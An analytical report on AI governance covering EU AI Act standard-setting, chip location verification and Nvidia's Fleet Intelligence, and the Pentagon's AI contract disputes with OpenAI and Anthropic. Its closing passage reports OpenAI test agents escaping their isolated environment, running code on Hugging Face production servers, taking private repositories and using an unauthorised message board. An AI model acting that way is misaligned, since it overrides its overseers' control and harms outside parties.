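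The claim that large companies dominate is hard to test because JTC 21 publishes neither its members' affiliations nor its minutes. The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that more than 200 experts had registered and that those from civil society were "clearly more numerous" than for other safety rules, but it had no official figures. Even if the comparison is right, civil society experts could still be a small minority. In August 2025 the Commission department responsible also told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so it is unclear how the Commission made the comparison. JTC 21 surveyed its participants in spring 2025, and 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, but ETUC cautions that the respondents may not be representative.

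In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again. She acknowledged that the Commission had explained how it monitors the committee and tries to include more groups, but said in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission has any legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

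The objection needs some adjustment for acceptable risk, because the experts on JTC 21 have so far declined to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable and have left that decision to each provider. A provider has a more direct interest in a lenient limit than a mixed committee would. Publishing the committee's membership would not change who sets the exam company's limit.

### Replies from the Commission's powers, the courts and expertise

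The Commission's main reply is that it has the final say over whether a standard becomes harmonised, because it can refuse to publish the standard's reference. The European Parliament and member states can object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards are late or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It also says that seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without drafting or voting, and that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

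The Commission has real powers over standards, but they are weakest on how much risk is acceptable. It says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standards bodies followed the proper procedure and the content matches the law's essential requirements. Article 9 requires only that someone judge the residual risk acceptable, so a standard that tells providers to make that judgement, without setting a level, arguably meets the requirement. The Commission also says it will check that the standards guarantee a level of protection. It could refuse the risk-management standard by arguing that a standard that sets no risk levels doesn't guarantee one. But refusal would cause further delay, and the EU has already had to postpone the duties once.

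The courts provide another check. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing the finished texts. It did not rule on access to minutes or lists of participants. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so a student with involuntary movements could still sue under discrimination law, whatever the company's criterion. But she would first have to learn that the software made more mistakes about people like her. A ruling in her favour might help nobody else, as with the tribunal decisions on Robodebt.

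The most practical reply is that nobody else has the knowledge to write the standards. They cover subjects as different as cybersecurity, event logs and computer vision testing, and members of parliament could not write them. The Commission's dozen reviewers could check drafts but would struggle to produce them all. Even critics of JTC 21 mostly ask for a more open and balanced committee rather than proposing to do without one.

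This reply is convincing for the methods of measurement. Experts should decide how to test exam software on students with disabilities and how many students a reliable test needs. It is less convincing for the 0.2% limit, because setting it requires knowing what the error rates mean for students but no special skill in building the software. The Commission could leave the methods to JTC 21 and set limits for particular uses itself through common specifications, after hearing from students and universities as well as providers. That would be slow, since Annex III covers uses from exams to border control, and officials would still depend on experts to tell them which limits are achievable. But students who thought the limit too lax could complain to a public authority that could change it for every provider.

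## Checking where AI chips are

US export controls on AI chips set a much clearer limit than the "acceptable" risk in the EU's AI Act. Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send the most advanced chips to certain countries. The government has let Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, but not the newer Blackwell chips. An unlicensed Blackwell chip in Shanghai clearly breaks the rule, but BIS has to find out that it is there, and the chip may have passed through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company after Nvidia sold it.

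### The scale of smuggling

Nobody has a reliable total for AI chips smuggled to China. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that would be 50,000 chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions a November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes the office of Senator Mike Rounds, which refers to reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

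These figures include only detected smuggling, and Nvidia's statements have been a poor guide to the rest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

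The senators asked mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after some of Nvidia's inspections of its shipments were blocked. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating, as is the Justice Department, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The lack of proof is weak evidence against smuggling, because inspectors could not see all the goods. Huang made his "no diversion" statement five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, although he says he learned the reason for that decision only in the week of the hearing.

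BIS has few people to do the checking instead. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a bill requiring checks on exported chips would give the agency enough extra work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, but the estimate doesn't mention visiting data centres.

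In May 2026 the Senate passed another bill that would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines their information leads to. That could help BIS find smugglers without more inspectors, but only when an insider is willing to talk. Many lawmakers want to get the evidence from the chips themselves.

### Measuring distance by delay

A server can limit how far away a chip is by timing its reply. It sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The signature identifies the chip. The delay limits the distance because no signal travels faster than light:

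distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km of the server. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit always holds, but the 1,000 km limit holds only if the signal went through fibre all the way.

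Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply within 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is in neither Hainan nor mainland China. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, can easily reply in that time.

A reply can be slow even when the chip is outside China, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 14 milliseconds to reply even over a perfectly straight fibre cable. The Singapore server could therefore never clear a chip in Bangkok, even if its licence allows it to be there. A server in Bangkok could, but China's border is only about 800 km away, so the reply would have to arrive within about 5 milliseconds. Whoever runs the checks therefore needs trusted servers in or near every country that receives many chips.

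A fast reply proves that the chip was within a certain distance at that moment. It doesn't show who was using the chip or for what, and a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without moving it.

The United States has begun to restrict such rentals too. In November 2026 BIS issued rules to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round its restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS can't learn from a location check whether a data centre follows the rules on remote access. Someone has to look at the centre's customer records and find out who owns the companies in them.

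### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a location check as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its data-centre chips. The customer installs a program that sends data on each chip's temperature, power use, workload and errors to Nvidia's cloud. The program cannot change the customer's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code. The service also checks whether anyone has tampered with a chip. The chip signs a record of its configuration, and Nvidia compares this with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The tampering check works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

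The service estimates a chip's location from the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide, citing Reuters, said this is about as accurate as estimating a location from an internet address. Nvidia told Wccftech that the result indicates the country. That is enough for a rule about countries, though the Bangkok example shows that the country is harder to identify when a border is nearby.

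Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia said that the service covered more than 100,000 chips and that the company would continue to inspect customers' sites.

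The announcement leaves out other foreign buyers, such as a manufacturer with its own data centre. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that it also gives no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalty for customers who refuse. The figure of 100,000 chips measures how widely customers have installed the software, not how much smuggling it has caught.

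### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some kind of location check compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

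The Chip Security Act doesn't go as far as Senator Elizabeth Warren, who says any chip leaving the country should carry a tag that shows where it goes. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Either location checks by signal or periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, and the department chooses. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill doesn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off, and the department may waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. Eastland's sources said that later changes to the text were minimal.

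Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, whereas some nuclear inspections are. The Megaspeed case supports her concern, since even Nvidia could not complete all its inspections there. She also objects to the deadlines. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until about the end of 2030.

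In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". If the association was right, a law that required signals could have halted legal exports, which was a reason to leave the department a choice.

But Nvidia seems to have thought otherwise. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. His account became more believable less than three weeks later, when Nvidia made its own software compulsory for some customers. Some supporters of the Act also have commercial interests, including GeoComply, Multibeam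 and Fortaegis, three developers of tracking technology that wrote to Congress in its favour and acknowledged that they would benefit.

### What follows a failed check

Suppose Nvidia checks 100,000 chips once a day, and broken cables, maintenance and slow networks cause one check in 1,000 to fail. That makes 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year, even if no chips are smuggled. Ten BIS employees with other work to do could not investigate them all. Engineers can reduce the number by adding servers, repeating each check, and grouping chips that share a machine. They can also estimate how many chips would go missing unnoticed if BIS waited a week instead of a day before acting on a failed check. But BIS has to decide how long to wait, because that means weighing missed smuggling against trouble for honest customers.

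The committee's text requires a report to BIS if, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, it still fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. The excerpts that Rehman quotes don't specify what BIS must do with the report. BIS could demand an inspection, refuse the next licence or start a prosecution, and each calls for different evidence. A missed reply might justify an inspection, but it would not prove that anyone had committed a crime.

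For now, Nvidia runs the servers, issues the verdicts and decides whether to keep selling. It knows the technology best and can act faster than a court, but it also earns money from the customers it checks. Huang told the senators that he had not informed Nvidia's board or the government of his personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. If BIS received each chip's results directly, or ran some of the servers itself, it would not have to rely on Nvidia to report its own customers. A Thai company that was wrongly failed would also need a way to appeal, and neither Nvidia's announcement nor the quoted parts of the Act provide one.

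### The fear of a remote switch

Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors and kill switches, which Nvidia denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch, and a chip's distance can be measured even if the chip can't be shut down remotely.

Engineers could combine location checks with remote shutdown by building a chip that stops working unless a server renews its permission after each successful check. This would be a much stronger control than a location check alone, because a smuggled chip would soon stop working instead of continuing to run. It would also let whoever controls the server shut down a foreign bank or hospital that depends on the chips. An attacker who took over the server could do the same, and a long server outage could have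 the same effect.

A buyer can read the published code of Nvidia's monitoring program and confirm that it only reads data. But Nvidia could later change the program, or a new US law could require a kill switch. A foreign government could therefore reasonably accept the current software and still worry about depending on Nvidia.

Privacy depends on what the software collects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says signal-based location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible if the check measures only signal delay, which reveals little more than a distance. Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia data on how hard each chip is working, which a location check doesn't need. Someone has to decide who may see that data and for what purpose, especially if BIS or a foreign rival of the data centre could obtain it.

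Other countries might accept the checks in return for more chips. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Representative Bill Huizenga's office, suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval, but he also worried about "vilifying an entire region". Malaysian companies have no vote on the American rules, but they can buy elsewhere if the conditions become too strict.

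### Verifying an international agreement

The same hardware might help states verify agreements with one another. Two governments could agree to limit how many advanced chips each has, or how much computing power anyone may use to train a single model. To check the first limit, they would need a list of all the chips and a way to confirm where each one is. Rehman argues that BIS should be required to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, partly because governments could use the records under a future treaty. The committee's version of the Act permits such a register but doesn't require it.

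Delay measurement suits states that distrust each other because each can run its own server, time the replies itself and rely on the same speed of light. They would still disagree about the chips' identity. The certificates that identify Nvidia's chips ultimately depend on Nvidia, so China would have to trust an American company not to issue false ones. Chips made in China would need their own certificates, which the United States would have to trust. A joint body could supervise the certificates and the register, but the two governments would have to agree on its staff, its right to inspect data centres and what would happen if it reported a violation.

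A limit on training is harder to verify. Fleet Intelligence can show that 10,000 chips in one place were busy for a month, but not whether they were training a forbidden model or answering questions from millions of users. To tell these apart, a verifier would need evidence about the computation, ideally without seeing trade secrets or private data. Reuel and colleagues list verification among their open problems, and the same evidence could also be used for the spying they warned about.

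Nvidia sells chips whose identity can be verified, and its customers run a country-level location check at commercial scale. But both serve one country's export rules and rely on one company's servers. Nobody has shown that they would work between rival countries, where each side might have reasons to hide chips and neither would accept checks run by the other's company.

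## Limits on military use: the Pentagon's terms with OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2026, two American companies tried to limit how their own government uses their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied mainly on a contract, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it as a security risk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accepted all lawful military uses but kept control of the servers and safety software.

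### Anthropic's two refusals

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

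That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put such a clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might buy the location records of a million phones. Its analysts could never read them all, but a model could summarise every owner's movements overnight. If the purchase is lawful, a clause allowing all lawful uses would probably cover the summaries too.

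Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The public disagreement was therefore about whether a supplier could hold the military to limits on these uses.

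On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

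More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. On 3 March he signed the formal designations under two statutes. The designations relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

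### The wording of OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines, which prohibit using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

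The contract is looser than the red lines in OpenAI's summary of it. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic refused. It prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause doesn't stop the system from directing it. The contract also cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires AI in autonomous systems to pass rigorous testing before use, but this requirement doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

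The surveillance clause was also weak at first. It ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only as far as existing legal authorities did. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and that this covers personal data bought from companies. The added words would prohibit using the million phone records, at least if the agency was tracking Americans on purpose. A dispute could still arise if the military monitored foreigners and collected Americans' messages in the process. OpenAI also said it had been assured that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use the service without a new agreement.

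OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so the limits would stay in place even if the government later relaxed its rules. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but the ban on directing such weapons refers only to "Department policy", which a Pentagon lawyer could read as whatever policy is in force at the time. An unpublished clause may settle the point, since OpenAI released only the wording it considered relevant.

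### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

OpenAI also relies on system architecture. It runs the model in the cloud and does not supply it for "edge" devices, such as a computer on board a drone. It argues that a cloud-only model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board.

This is true of some weapons. An interceptor has to react to an incoming missile within fractions of a second, and a drone whose radio link is jammed cannot consult a distant data centre. Other weapons have both the time and the connection. Suppose a drone circles above a road looking for rocket launchers and sends photographs by satellite to a model in the cloud, which decides whether to attack. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km above the equator. The photograph travels up and down, and so does the reply:

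delay ≥ 4 × 36,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.5 seconds

If the model takes another three seconds to examine the photograph, the drone receives the answer after 3.5 seconds, soon enough to attack a parked launcher. Simpler software on board can steer the drone and release the weapon, so the drone can attack a target that no person chose even though the model runs only in the cloud.

Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out weapons that need very fast or uninterrupted decisions from the model. For slower weapons, OpenAI still depends on the contract and on noticing what the Pentagon is doing. The cloud makes monitoring easier because every request passes through safety software that OpenAI runs, which can block the response.

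Anthropic had no such control. The California court found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude's training might still make it tend to refuse some tasks, but Anthropic would not know how the customer was using it. OpenAI therefore has good reason to say that its limits are more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract.

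### What OpenAI's classifiers could see

OpenAI's safety software includes classifiers, programs that flag requests or answers that may break a rule. OpenAI says that running and updating the classifiers will help it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

A classifier could catch a blunt request, such as one to compile files on a list of American protesters. Many breaches would be harder to recognise because they depend on facts outside the text. An analyst might upload 5,000 phone locations and ask which phones were at two particular addresses on the same day. The request wouldn't show whether the owners were Americans or whether a judge had approved the search. An officer might send an aerial photograph and ask for the coordinates of the object most likely to be a rocket launcher. The request would be the same whether a commander then studied the answer for ten minutes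 or a program sent it straight to a drone.

OpenAI's engineers could narrow this gap by requiring each request to include a signed record of where the data came from and who would approve a strike. But the Pentagon would have to agree to provide these records, and OpenAI would have to trust what the Pentagon wrote in them. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the missing facts are not in the text it classifies.

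OpenAI staff with security clearances might learn some of those facts. The company says that cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but it doesn't say whether they will see individual operations or be able to stop one. Operations probably won't need their approval, since Michael faulted Anthropic in his memo for asking for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Staff who discovered a breach might be unable to tell the public, because the work is classified.

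OpenAI is outside the military chain of command, which makes its checks independent in one sense. But the Pentagon pays OpenAI, and the published terms don't give the results of those checks to anyone outside the two organisations. In a memo to his employees, which The Information published and the government later submitted to the California court, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day the Pentagon cut off his own company, and the phrase is too dismissive of software that can block a request. OpenAI can monitor the traffic, but "verify" is too strong a word because OpenAI cannot confirm from the traffic alone that the Pentagon is keeping to the limits.

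### Breach and termination

OpenAI and the Pentagon could also disagree about what counts as a breach. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, while the contract allows the Pentagon all lawful uses. If a classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon's lawyers considered lawful, each side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement. The published clauses don't specify who would settle the dispute. Several of their limits also depend on law and Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon's lawyers will normally interpret first.

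OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violates the terms, though it doesn't expect to need to. It would first have to discover the violation, and termination wouldn't help anyone the military had already watched or attacked. Termination would also stop harmless uses such as translation, so OpenAI would have reason to hesitate over a single doubtful case, particularly during a war. Blocking one kind of request would be more proportionate, but it could reopen the dispute over who interprets the contract.

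Cloud deployment does at least let OpenAI enforce a termination by switching off its service, whereas Claude Gov would have kept running on systems that Anthropic could not reach. But Anthropic's experience suggests how the government might respond. Hegseth designated the company a security risk even though Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

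### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case concerned the first statute, Section 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. She reasoned that the statute was aimed at covert attacks, while Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

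The government's technical case had shrunk by then. Michael had claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither after delivery, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim it based largely on the company's public statements.

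Lin doubted that the officials themselves believed in the danger. Michael had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it an unacceptable threat, and by April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also ignored its own safeguards. It left no record of considering milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official required by the regulations. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

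Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and use another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the Pentagon had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court declined to suspend the designation under that act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial risk to "a single private company" against interference with how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

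The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product, and it doesn't mention an adversary. The National Law Review explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive was irrelevant. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to passages quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

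Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports Katsas's observation that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In a 2025 example from the California record, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

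At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair concern about using AI in war, but it applies to OpenAI's models as much as to Claude.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude. It excused the lack of a prior hearing because the government needed to act quickly. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety, which the company had published for years without retaliation.

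Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. Her reading makes better sense of the list, because if "manipulate" includes any way of arranging or controlling a product, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage. But the list also includes "extract data", which a company can do without malice.

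The difference in wording can explain why one designation failed and the other survived, but not why the two courts disagreed about the government's motive, since they considered largely the same events. The failed negotiation is a sufficient reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude. But Hegseth's announcement also forbade, for example, a company that makes army boots from using Claude in its accounts department. The failed negotiation is a poor reason for that wider ban, and Lin's explanation of it is more convincing.

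The designation under the 2018 act remains in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation, according to The National Law Review. Contractors may therefore still have to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not ruled on the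 request when he wrote on 20 November.

### Technical control as a reason for exclusion

The D.C. Circuit's reading could also apply to OpenAI. The National Law Review points out that an online software provider might count as a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. OpenAI can cut off the Pentagon, block individual requests and change its classifiers. This gives it more power to "operate, or control" its product than Anthropic had with Claude Gov after delivery.

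The Pentagon agreed to this arrangement. To designate OpenAI, it would have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The D.C. Circuit readily accepted such findings in Anthropic's case. If OpenAI's software blocked a mission that the Pentagon considered lawful, Hegseth could cite the majority's reasoning against OpenAI.

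Suppliers therefore face a dilemma. The Pentagon could have ignored Anthropic's usage policy without Anthropic noticing. It can't so easily ignore software that refuses to answer, so it may come to regard that software as defective. Better engineering worsens this conflict, because a more reliable limit is a greater obstacle to a customer who wants to cross it. Congress could settle part of the conflict by specifying whether the government may exclude a supplier as a security risk over a limit the supplier has openly declared, or may only decline to buy from that supplier.

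### Who should decide lawful military use

The strongest argument against Anthropic is about democracy. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to one that becomes part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Katsas likewise wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

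Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove Amodei from Anthropic. If every supplier set its own conditions, a commander's options would depend on which company's software was installed. Companies can also change their conditions for profit. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, a company executive could have decided whether an operation went ahead, which no military could reasonably accept. Amodei has denied trying to limit the use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner", and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

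The argument is stronger against Anthropic's refusal on surveillance than against its refusal on autonomous weapons. Anthropic trained Claude and knows a good deal about how it fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons was partly technical evidence, like an aircraft maker's warning about maximum load. The Pentagon could run its own tests and disagree. Anthropic's claim that surveillance law is out of date is mainly a political judgement, and a company has no special authority to make that judgement for the country.

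But the democratic argument shows only that the Pentagon may refuse Anthropic's conditions and buy elsewhere, which Lin also accepted. It doesn't show that a company must sell its product for every lawful purpose or face penalties beyond losing the contract. It also depends on voters and Congress being able to find out how the military uses AI, but much of that use is classified. The word "lawful" also leaves the executive a lot of freedom, because some of the limits in OpenAI's contract depend on Pentagon policy, which the defence secretary can change without a vote in Congress.

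Congress could write the limits into law instead. For example, it could prohibit mass surveillance with purchased data or require a named officer to approve each strike. It could also give an inspector access to the records of OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI's software would then help enforce public rules instead of a company's red lines. For now, the Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials.

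## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI designed its safety software for the Pentagon to limit what a customer could do. In July 2026, the company lost control of AI agents in its own tests. Over about two and a half days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI hadn't told them to and didn't find out for a week.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet, but the isolation failed. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.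 A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents using the internet without permission. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether the team could halt the work or whom it told.

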